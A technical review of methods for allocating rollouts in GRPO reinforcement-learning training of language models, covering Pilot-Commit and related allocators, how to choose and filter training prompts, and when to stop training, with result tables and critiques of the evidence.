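Giving every prompt the same number of samples wastes rollouts, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct solved many of the MATH training problems at the first attempt but needed at least eight attempts for more than 28% of the set. Difficulty also changes during training as the policy learns to solve problems it used to fail, so sample counts chosen before the run would soon be out of date.

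### The general problem

Suppose a batch has B_p prompts and a total of N rollouts, and the developer chooses a number of samples n_j for each prompt j. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues write the choice as

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_{B_p}} \mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{rewards})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{B_p} n_j = N$$

U is a training utility, a measure of how much the policy will learn from a set of rewards. The formula uses an expected value because the rewards are unknown until the policy has written the answers.

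Different utilities can lead to opposite allocations. Suppose 16 rollouts are split between two prompts, one that the policy solves 50% of the time and one that it solves 5% of the time. If U counts the prompts with both correct and wrong answers, an equal split gives 1.33 such prompts on average. The best split gives 1.37, with 6 samples for the easier prompt and 10 for the harder one. If U instead adds up the variance of the reward over all the samples, each sample adds 0.25 on the easier prompt and 0.05 on the harder one, so the easier prompt should get all 16.

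### How Pilot-Commit works

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* describes Pilot-Commit, which tries out many prompts with a few samples and spends the rest of the budget on the informative ones. With 128 prompts per batch and 64 samples for each, a training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 pilot answers to each of 384 prompts, three times as many prompts as it will train on.
2. The system keeps the prompts on which 12.5% to 75% of the pilot answers were correct, which means 2 to 12 out of 16.
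3. The policy writes 48 more answers to each of 128 kept prompts.
4. The optimiser updates the policy on all 64 answers to each of these prompts.

If more than 128 prompts pass the filter, the extras wait in a buffer for up to four steps. Prompts that were too hard come back in the next pass over the training set, and prompts whose 16 answers were all correct are removed from the set permanently. To save time, the pilot for each step overlaps with the main sampling for the step before, so pilot answers come from a slightly older policy.

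Each Pilot-Commit step uses 384 × 16 + 128 × 48 = 12,288 rollouts, compared with 8,192 for GRPO. Pilot-Commit therefore saves rollouts only if it reaches the same score in fewer than two thirds as many training steps as GRPO.

The team's argument for prompts of medium difficulty assumes that all correct answers to a prompt push the weights in one direction and all wrong answers in another. GRPO's update is then largest when half of the answers are correct. For rewards of 1 or 0, its size is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. At p = 12.5% the update is still 66% of its largest size, and at 5% it is 44%. The argument is therefore a good reason to skip prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, but a weaker reason to skip hard prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

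The team's tests on a 1.5B policy also suggest that the exact limits matter little. Removing the upper limit left final accuracy about the same, and removing the lower limit lowered it slightly.

### Rollouts needed to match GRPO and DAPO

DAPO changes both the loss and the way the system fills a batch. The policy writes a full set of answers to each prompt, and the system discards prompts whose answers all get the same reward, then samples new prompts until the batch is full. Every prompt in the update is informative, but the discarded answers have already used compute. If half of the prompts are discarded, filling the batch takes twice as many answers. Pilot-Commit can reject a prompt after 16 answers instead of 64.

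In the comparison, DAPO sampled 384 prompts at every step, so it always used three times as many rollouts as GRPO, even when fewer would have filled the batch. This probably exaggerates Pilot-Commit's advantage over DAPO and makes GRPO the fairer baseline.

The team trained four sizes of Qwen model on mathematics problems and counted the rollouts each method used before it first reached a target accuracy, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks. The target was usually GRPO's best score:

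| Policy, samples per prompt | Target | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 128 | 44.0% | 10.57M | 15.97M | 42.02M |
| 4B, 64 | 47.3% | 1.66M | 2.50M | never |
| 8B, 64 | 47.3% | 1.04M | 1.56M | 2.70M |
| 14B, 64 | 57.0% | 2.15M | 4.10M | 4.92M |
| 1.5B, 16 | 41.3% | 1.93M | 1.97M | 4.49M |
| 4B, 16 | 45.0% | 0.51M | 0.73M | 1.69M |
| 8B, 16 | 47.1% | 0.47M | 0.63M | 1.26M |
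| 14B, 16 | 54.3% | 0.51M | 0.52M | never |

With 64 or 128 samples per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit. With 16, it needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as many for the 4B and 8B models, and about the same number for the 1.5B and 14B models. The pilot takes up a larger share of a small budget. With 16 samples, 8 are pilot samples, and a Pilot-Commit step uses twice as many rollouts as a GRPO step.

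For the 4B and 14B policies with 64 samples, the target was Pilot-Commit's best score. Pilot-Commit reached it faster than GRPO, but GRPO reached it too, so Pilot-Commit's best average score was no higher than GRPO's.

DAPO failed to reach the target within the 500-step limit in two settings. The failure at 14B with 16 samples is surprising, because DAPO had only informative prompts in its batches and used about 3 million rollouts, six times as many as GRPO needed. Chance or unstable training is a more likely cause than the choice of prompts. The counts have no error bars, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

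### Other ways to allocate samples

AdaRoll-GRPO, by Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, plans within a single batch, choosing the next prompt to sample after every answer. For each prompt, it starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates these probabilities as results come in. Before training, the team computes the best choice for every possible tally of right and wrong answers and stores it in a table. They tried six utilities and chose the one that maximises the lowest reward variance of any prompt in the batch.

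The table grows very quickly with batch size. The team reports using four prompts and 16 rollouts per GPU in its 8B runs, which gives about 735,000 possible tallies. Eight prompts and 32 rollouts would give more than 2 trillion.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) introduces CERO, which plans sampling over the whole run. CERO keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate p and uses it to estimate the variance p(1 − p). The variance estimate is 0.23 for a prompt with 4 correct answers out of 8, 0.08 for one with 0 out of 8, and 0.17 for a new prompt. The value of further samples falls as a prompt accumulates them. CERO gives a prompt the maximum number of samples if their value exceeds a threshold, and none otherwise. The threshold rises when the run is using up its budget too quickly. The estimates combine results from every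 earlier version of the policy, so they can lag behind its progress.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a method called Rollout-GDRO, which groups prompts by how often the policy has recently solved them at least once in eight attempts. During training, it adjusts the number of samples per prompt in each group while keeping the average at 4. They motivate the method by deriving that the update is least noisy when each group's samples per prompt are proportional to the square root of its gradient variance, so a group with four times the variance would get twice as many samples per prompt.

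In *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set aside 10% of each target benchmark to guide L2RR. After each update, L2RR raises the sampling probability of training prompts whose gradients point towards better results on these held-out problems, and lowers it for prompts that keep giving uniform results. It also gives more samples to the prompts that most influence this choice of prompts.

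| Method | What it estimates | Planning horizon | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Pass rate of each prompt | One batch | MATH accuracy of an 8B policy rose from 42.6% with GRPO to 48.6% |
| CERO | Reward variance of each prompt | All passes over the training set | Average contest scores 1.5 to 6.0 points above GRPO's, for policies of 1.5B to 7B |
| Rollout-GDRO | Value of extra samples for each difficulty group | Whole run, with a fixed average per step | best@8 9% to 11% higher than GRPO's in relative terms, or 5 to 6 points, for policies of 1.7B to 8B |
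| L2RR | Each prompt's effect on a target dataset | Whole run, adjusted at each step | A 1.5B policy averaged 50.3% with 3.0M rollouts, compared with DAPO's 47.7% with 7.6M |

### How far to trust the gains

AdaRoll-GRPO often gives extra samples to prompts whose answers have all been correct so far, because one wrong answer would make them informative, whereas Pilot-Commit drops those prompts. Both can beat equal allocation because their training conditions differ. AdaRoll-GRPO made one pass over the data with an average of 8 samples per prompt, so a prompt it skipped would never come back. Pilot-Commit made several passes over its data, and a rule that works in one of these settings may not work in the other.

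Moradi Kalarde and colleagues' method improved results for all 42 combinations of model, dataset and GRPO variant that they tested. However, they chose the utility by comparing test-set scores, which probably inflates the gains somewhat. Zong and colleagues claim that CERO won every comparison, but their 7B policy scored 11.9% with CERO and 12.5% with GRPO on one set of contest problems.

Panaganti and colleagues compared their method with GRPO at 4 samples per prompt, where a prompt's samples often all get the same result, and reported each run's peak checkpoint. They also tried giving harder groups more weight in the update without changing the number of samples. This raised best@8 by 5 to 7 points, about as much as moving rollouts did. Reweighting is simpler, so a developer could try it first.

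L2RR's accuracy has better statistical support, because Zhang and colleagues repeated each run five times and the lead over DAPO at 1.5B is nearly three times its standard error. But L2RR used the held-out target problems to guide training, while the other methods used them only to select a checkpoint. AR3PO, which adapts sample counts and reuses old answers without a target set, reached 48.9% with 2.5M rollouts. The target set therefore seems to improve accuracy more than it reduces sampling.

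All these experiments used automatic checks and policies of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether the savings hold for much larger policies.

### Bias from choosing prompts by their own results

Pilot-Commit trains on the same pilot answers that it used to select the prompt, so lucky results can get a prompt into the batch. A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time passes the filter 19% of the time. When it does, on average 14% of the pilot answers and about 7% of all 64 answers are correct. The team doesn't analyse this effect.

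For rewards of 1 or 0, the bias is probably mild. The filter depends only on how many pilot answers are correct, not which ones, so the correct and wrong answers that remain are still typical of their kind. Leaving aside clipping and the delay between the pilot and the update, the filter therefore changes the size of a prompt's expected update but not its direction. It does shift the balance between prompts towards those of medium difficulty.

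With a learned reward, scores may vary between answers because the reward model is inconsistent. A filter that favours high variance would then select the prompts that the reward model scores least reliably. The Pilot-Commit paper lists noisy rewards as an open problem.

Permanent removal carries a different risk, that of discarding prompts the policy doesn't reliably solve. A prompt with a pass rate of 75% has a 10% chance of 8 correct answers out of 8, but only a 1% chance of 16 out of 16. The team chose 16 pilot answers for this reason, although 8 were slightly more efficient. Removal is also a problem if the policy later forgets how to solve a prompt. In a GRPO run, only 81% of the prompts that the policy had fully solved in the second pass were still fully solved in the third.

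### Savings in GPU-hours and over long runs

At 14B with 64 samples per prompt, a step on 64 H200 GPUs took 248 seconds with GRPO, 299 with Pilot-Commit and 453 with DAPO. The rollout counts imply that GRPO needed about 500 steps to reach the target, Pilot-Commit 175 and DAPO 200, or roughly 34, 15 and 25 hours. GRPO used 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit but about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours, because Pilot-Commit makes fewer updates and GRPO's updates took almost as long as its sampling. DAPO used 2.3 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit but about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. GRPO reached the target only at its last step, when scores usually change slowly and small random differences can greatly change when a run reaches the target.

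L2RR's savings are also smaller in time than in rollouts. It used 2.5 times fewer rollouts than DAPO, but sampling over 1,000 steps was about 1.7 times faster, taking about 24 hours instead of 41. The rollout count includes answers to training prompts but not any that the method needs for the target problems.

AdaRoll-GRPO could lose more of its advantage because each choice depends on the previous answer's result. Looking up a choice in the table takes almost no time, but if the system follows this order strictly, each GPU has to finish one answer before it starts the next, and GPUs are most efficient when they generate many at once. AdaRoll-GRPO could therefore use more GPU-hours than GRPO for the same number of rollouts.

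There is little evidence on how adaptive allocation performs in long runs. Pilot-Commit's runs lasted 1,000 steps at 1.5B and 500 at larger sizes, where longer training became unstable. Its 14B policy with 64 samples peaked lower than GRPO's on five of seven benchmarks after the same number of steps, despite using 1.5 times as many rollouts. Khatri and colleagues' long runs also suggest that adaptive allocation may not raise the final score, since removing single components from a stable recipe hardly changed the score at which training levelled off. A planner should expect adaptive allocation to reach a given score sooner, but not count on a higher final score.

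Pilot-Commit also goes through prompts faster than GRPO, which matters when the training set is small. In 1,000 steps on about 85,000 problems, GRPO made roughly 1.5 passes over the data, while Pilot-Commit made about 6.2 passes over a set that shrank as solved problems were removed. GRPO reached higher accuracy for the same number of prompts used.

Before adopting any of these methods, a developer can use a short GRPO run, at the intended number of samples per prompt, to estimate how much they could reduce sampling. If 40% of the rollouts go to prompts whose samples all get the same reward, skipping those prompts would cut sampling by at most 40%, a factor of about 1.7. Larger reductions would have to come from choosing better among the informative prompts, and the trial samples offset part of any reduction.

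## Choosing the number, variety and difficulty of training prompts

Adaptive sampling can only choose among prompts the developer has already collected, so the developer has to decide before the run how many to collect, which subjects to cover and how hard the prompts should be. Results on quantity seem to conflict. Some teams have trained on a handful of problems and matched the results of training on thousands, while others needed larger or more varied sets to keep improving.

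### Very small training sets

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded the reward on each problem in every pass over the set. They then scored each problem by how closely its reward followed the average:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

Here r_i^k is the reward on problem i in pass k, and r̄^k is the average over all problems in that pass. A problem whose reward rises in step with the average scores close to 1, and a problem that the policy always solves scores 0. The team kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again on those alone:

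| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| All 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| 1,389 selected | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| 1,389 random | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |

Training on the selected problems worked as well as training on the full set. It led by 7 problems out of 500 on MATH500, which is too small a lead to show that it worked better. The random subset produced only a little over half of the full set's gain, so quantity matters when nobody has selected the problems. The selection also required a run on the full set, so it saves compute only if developers train on the same problems again.

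Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on batches of 128 copies of the problem, sampling 8 answers to each copy. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems in the pool gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Most of the problems the team tried individually raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

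### How one problem can teach anything

A policy that trains on one prompt still trains on many texts, because it writes 1,024 new answers at every step. For training to work, some of these answers must be right and others wrong. One problem that worked well is to find a wind speed, which reduces to taking the cube root of 2,048. The result is about 12.7, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the policy's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. The policy could already do almost all of the algebra, and answers matching the label were common enough to learn from.

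Much of the gain had little to do with learning mathematics. The starting model often failed to give a usable final answer, and the team found that correcting the format explained a large part of the improvement from training on some single problems and on the full set. They also trained the policy with no reward, using only the bonus for varied output. After 20 steps, it scored 63.4% on MATH500 and averaged 25.0% across the six benchmarks. Training without telling the policy which answers were correct therefore produced about three quarters of the single problem's gain on MATH500 and two fifths of its gain on the average.

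The policy learned to solve its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its average test score kept rising slowly, gaining another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in one run. A few wrong answers are enough to keep the training going. If the policy solves the problem 99% of the time, 8% of groups of 8 answers contain a wrong one, so about 10 of the 128 groups at each step are informative. The bonus for varied output helped to maintain this mix of right and wrong answers, and without it the scores improved little after step 150.

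Such runs mostly bring out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The Qwen2.5-Math models had seen a great deal of mathematics. Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with all 1,209. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length, benefited more from the larger set. Its OlympiadBench score rose from 30.2% to 39.3% with one problem and to 46.5% with 1,209. Extra problems therefore seem to matter more once the model has learned the basic format and habits of reasoning.

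*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. Since a mathematics problem contains no chemistry, the policy must have made better use of what it already knew. A developer who wants to teach something that pretraining left out can't rely on these results.

### When extra prompts help

A longer run needs more prompts because the policy eventually overfits to a small set. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from using each problem up to 25 times. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps with 128 prompts per batch would need about 5,000 problems. Prompts beyond the minimum help only if they add something new.

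Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Scores levelled off early in both runs, and the larger set did not improve them in proportion to its size. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the smaller set worked better, even though the compute budget stayed the same and the policy trained on each problem fewer times. This mixture of 45,000 problems also outperformed the 81,000 real ones on most programming measures.

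A teacher model wrote synthetic problems, starting from a snippet of code, and a student model tried each one 32 times. The teacher made a problem harder if the student succeeded in more than 65% of its attempts, and easier if the student never succeeded. Six rounds of this produced related problems of varying difficulty. Starting from random code snippets gave better results than starting from solutions to problems in the existing set, which suggests that the variety of the new problems was part of the benefit.

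With learned rewards, extra prompts can also expose the reward model's errors. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a ByteDance paper, reports that adding about 5 million prompts to an original 1 million brought no improvement. Scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell. The reward model had rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read these answers, they found many were worse than the references and used patterns that the reward model overrated.

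The team then kept only the new prompts with the lowest reward scores, about a tenth of the total, and trained on these together with the original million. A policy with about 150 billion parameters scored 35.1 on a hard set of test questions, compared with 34.0 after training on the original prompts alone. The overrated answers are further evidence that an imperfect reward model also caused Hou and colleagues' early plateau with 200,000 prompts. Developers who use a learned reward should therefore read a sample of high-scoring answers to new prompts before paying to collect more.

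### Mixing mathematics, code and puzzles

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B Base with GRPO on each combination of three subjects. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, two programming tests and two puzzle tests. The code score in the last row is calculated from the other averages.

| Training subjects | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
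|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Training on all three subjects gave the best overall average, although the puzzle score was 12 points lower than with puzzles alone. Leaving out code was the riskiest choice, because training on mathematics and puzzles together cut the code score by 23 points. Runs with more subjects also used more prompts, so the table doesn't show that variety is better for a fixed amount of data.

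The narrowest training set did the most damage. Training only on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, lowered the base model's average code score from 67.5 to 29.6. With general mathematics problems added, the score fell to 64.2. The instruct version lost only 2.3 points from Countdown training, probably because supervised fine-tuning had made its responses to different kinds of request more stable.

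Some of the apparent loss of ability comes from a mismatch in prompt format. After training on logic puzzles, the instruct model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt template used in training and 1.8% with the standard Qwen template. Unless developers test the policy with the template that users will have, they may mistake a formatting failure for harm caused by the subject of the training prompts.

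Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared training 7B and 32B models on 3,000 prompts from one subject with training them on all 18,000 prompts from six subjects. The mixture matched or beat single-subject training on most tests. Mathematics, code and science also improved when the models trained on other subjects. Logic, simulating programs and reasoning about tables improved little without their own training data, probably because the models had seen less of them in pretraining. The mixture had six times as many prompts as each single-subject set, so the result is good evidence that the subjects didn't interfere much with each other, but not that mixing saves compute.

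Specialised training can still produce better results in its own subject. The team's 32B model, trained on the full mixed dataset, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size that another team trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5%. On zebra puzzles, the mixed model scored 45.2% and the mathematics model 0.5%.

General chat adds the problem of over-optimisation. In the ByteDance experiments, scores on tasks with automatic checks rose throughout training. Tasks where the reward model could compare answers with a known solution improved until about step 2,800, and tasks without a known solution only until about step 2,100. The team therefore started with code, then added mathematics, and brought in the other tasks later. For the larger policy, this order added about 1 point in both code and science but only 0.3 overall, on top of the gain from selecting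 prompts. Delaying open-ended tasks makes sense when their reward model is weak, but there is little evidence of a large benefit.

### Adding environments for agents

A policy that uses tools trains in environments, which are simulated settings with tools, data and tasks, so the number of environments matters as well as the number of tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) tested 50, 75 and 85 environments on Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 8B, and scores on a test of conversations with tool use rose with each increase. The paper interprets the smaller gain from 75 to 85 as diminishing returns, but a smaller gain would be expected anyway because that step added only 10 environments, while the previous one added 25.

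*Agent-World* (2026) describes a much larger set of 1,978 environments with 19,822 different tools. The developers kept a task only if a test agent solved it in at least two of five attempts. Their 8B policy scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a tool-use benchmark, outperforming several other models trained on synthetic environments. However, before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned from 40,000 example runs written by a stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning or from the number of environments.

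More training in a fixed set of environments can make an agent perform worse in new ones. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which scores in unseen environments fell while scores in the training environments improved. A developer building an agent for varied work should therefore test it in environments left out of training, as well as on new tasks from the training environments.

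### Why prompts of medium difficulty carry the most information

When an automatic check gives scores of 1 or 0, a prompt's average score equals its pass rate p. Since the square of 1 is 1 and the square of 0 is 0, the average squared score is also p, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate p is 50%. It falls to 0.19 at a pass rate of 25% or 75%, and to 0.05 at 5% or 95%. The average size of the advantage before any rescaling is 2p(1 − p), which also peaks at 50%. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses relations like these to explain why selection methods that look different often choose similar prompts.

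The peak at a 50% pass rate is flatter in practice because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation. Reward variance also doesn't fully determine the gradient, since two prompts with equal pass rates can move the weights by different amounts. Variance is therefore a weak reason to prefer a pass rate of 50% over 30%.

Developers have to estimate a prompt's pass rate, p, from a limited number of attempts. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points with 8 attempts and 9 with 32. Sancaktar and colleagues used 32 because estimates from 8 were too noisy. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes another problem, which affects methods that train a model to predict pass rates. If half of a group of similar-looking questions are trivial and half are impossible, the model predicts 50% for each, even though none of them gives any training signal. The Goldilocks method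 avoids this error by predicting the variation in reward directly.

### What difficulty filters change

Cheng, Hao and colleagues filtered their data by having a weaker and a stronger model each attempt every problem 16 times. They removed problems that the weaker model solved at least 15 times, because a model would learn little from them. They also removed problems that the stronger model never solved or solved less often than the weaker one, because both patterns can indicate a wrong label. These filters and some stricter rules for mathematics and science left about 92,000 of the 210,000 examples.

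Rules like these also discard good problems by chance. A stronger model that solves a sound problem 10% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 19% of the time. If both models solve a problem half the time, the weaker one solves it more often in 43% of such tests. Requiring a clear gap between the two models before assuming the label is wrong would avoid much of this loss.

The team compared the filtered mathematics set with the unfiltered one by training Qwen2.5-7B Base for 200 steps on each:

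| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (easy programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (hard programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |

Training on harder problems improved performance in mathematics, but accuracy on easy programming problems collapsed after about 100 steps. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook*, in which a policy trained only on problems it had never solved became worse at easier ones. If the finished model has to do more than hard mathematics, the filter should keep some easy prompts.

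Partial credit is an alternative to removing hard prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a policy on difficult grid puzzles and rewarded it only when every cell was right. Successes were so rare that training collapsed. With a reward proportional to the number of correct cells, the policy could learn, although its score later fell. On an easier set of logic puzzles, the all-or-nothing reward gave the best final result, so partial credit is worth trying mainly when the policy almost never succeeds.

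### Curricula and re-grading

A curriculum changes the mix of difficulties during training. The simplest goes from easy to hard. Others adjust the target difficulty based on recent rewards, or sample prompts in proportion to p(1 − p). *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also lists a method that skips prompts whose recent answers were uninformative, which avoids generating answers that DAPO would discard.

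Li, Pan and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with three to eight sub-questions, moving from easy to hard with 175 steps at each of the six levels. Final accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 94.3% when they mixed all the levels from the start. Accuracy reached 99.7% when they also replaced the reference model with the current policy and reset the optimiser after each level. Replacing the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point under the same KL penalty, which may explain part of this last gain.

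Puzzles suit a curriculum because each level builds on the one before. Sancaktar and colleagues warn that real programming problems often lack this structure, and that a policy's answers become less varied during training. A policy that trains too long on easy problems may no longer vary its answers enough to explore the hard ones.

Difficulty also depends on the model, so difficulty grades assigned before training go out of date. Once the model solves a problem 95% of the time, only 34% of its groups of 8 answers contain both right and wrong answers. Meanwhile, some problems it could not solve at the start become useful.

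Training already produces the data needed for re-grading, because every group of answers gives a new estimate of its prompt's pass rate. *LEEPS* (2026) uses the non-trivial ratio, the share of prompts in a batch that get both right and wrong answers, which developers can track with the same data. A falling ratio means the set needs re-grading or harder prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that pass-rate methods assume pass-or-fail scores, and for rubric-based rewards it proposes measuring how well the scores separate a prompt's answers.

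### Preparing and maintaining a prompt set

The following procedure puts these results together. It assumes automatic checks, with changes for learned rewards where they matter.

1. Remove duplicates, so that the next step doesn't grade the same question twice. Cheng, Hao and colleagues deleted a question if its whole text appeared inside another, which removed 27% of their mathematics data. Similarity scores wrongly flagged different questions that shared a template. Remove any question that also appears in the evaluation set, since many mathematics collections reuse past competition problems.
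2. Grade each prompt with the starting model, using the training template. Sixteen answers add 10% to the rollouts of a run that makes 10 passes with 16 samples per prompt, but they double the rollouts of a run that makes one pass. In the second case, grade a random sample and use it to decide which sources to keep.
3. Filter out prompts that the model almost always solves, but keep some if easy tasks matter. Set aside those it never solves for later in the run. Delete them only if a stronger model also fails repeatedly or the answer turns out to be wrong.
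4. Check the verifier or reward model. Read some prompts where a weak model beats a strong one by a wide margin, and some where every answer fails. Wrong labels do most harm when the policy can guess them. In the single-problem experiment, a wrong but guessable label gave 57.0% on MATH500, while a label that the policy could never produce gave 64.4%. With a learned reward, read the highest-scoring answers too.
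5. Add subjects that the finished model will need, starting with those that were rare in pretraining. A few thousand prompts for each were enough to produce gains in the 7B and 32B experiments. Introduce tasks with a weak reward model late.
6. Re-grade from the training rollouts after each pass. Bring back the difficult prompts and retire those that the policy solves reliably.
7. Watch for overfitting with two held-out sets, one from the training subjects and one from subjects or environments left out of training. If scores on the first fall while training scores rise, add prompts or stop. If only the second falls, add variety, because more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help.

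## Deciding how long to train

Overfitting is a clear reason to end a run, but scores on new problems often level off long before they fall. A developer then has to judge whether more training would still improve the model slowly, and whether those gains justify the compute.

### Fast gains, then a plateau

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500. The last column gives best@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, which most papers on this question call pass@256:

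| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 | Held-out problems, best@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 34.5% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 76.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised the pass rate on held-out problems by 14.9 points, and the next 300 added only 3.2. Those 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems. With 128 prompts per step, the policy had seen each training problem about 29 times by the end, slightly more than the 25 repeats that Tan and colleagues found harmless. The small training set therefore probably explains part of the gap between the training and held-out gains.

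The pattern also appears with more problems and fewer repeats. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B policy for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Over the last 15 passes, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the pass rate on MATH500 stayed near 72% and the average pass rate on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

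Chen and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate over the run, which made later updates smaller and may have contributed to this plateau.

Small tests can also hide slow progress. In *T1: Terminal Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a policy that works in a computer terminal solved 44 of 89 tasks at the start and 50 after 10 training steps. From step 20 to step 60, it solved between 49 and 51. A score near 56% on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a further gain of 2 or 3 points.

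### ProRL, a run that kept improving

Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to train past the plateau. It trained a 1.5B-parameter policy for about 2,000 steps, after the policy had already learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 H100s (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Up RL*).

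The training set had 136,000 prompts in five subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Programs checked all the answers and gave partial credit in code, puzzles and instruction following. The algorithm was GRPO with two parts of DAPO, one that skips prompts whose answers all get the same score and one that lets unlikely words gain probability faster.

The main danger in a long training run is that the policy's answers become too similar for GRPO to learn from. The team therefore sampled at a high temperature of 1.2. At 0.6, both the reward and the AIME 2024 score dropped early in training. They also kept a small KL penalty.

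In a long run, the KL penalty eventually holds back further learning, so the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. They usually did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and often changed another setting too:

| Stage | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four subjects, 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then became unstable |
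| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again, with little change in answer length |
| 3 | Instruction following added | Answers suddenly grew longer because the policy repeated itself |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that don't end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 samples per prompt instead of 16, two resets | Scores and answer length rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 samples per prompt | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

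The second stage is the best evidence for resets because the reset was the only change. When the team continued the first stage without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. The later stages also used new settings, so the benefit of more steps can't be separated from the benefit of those settings.

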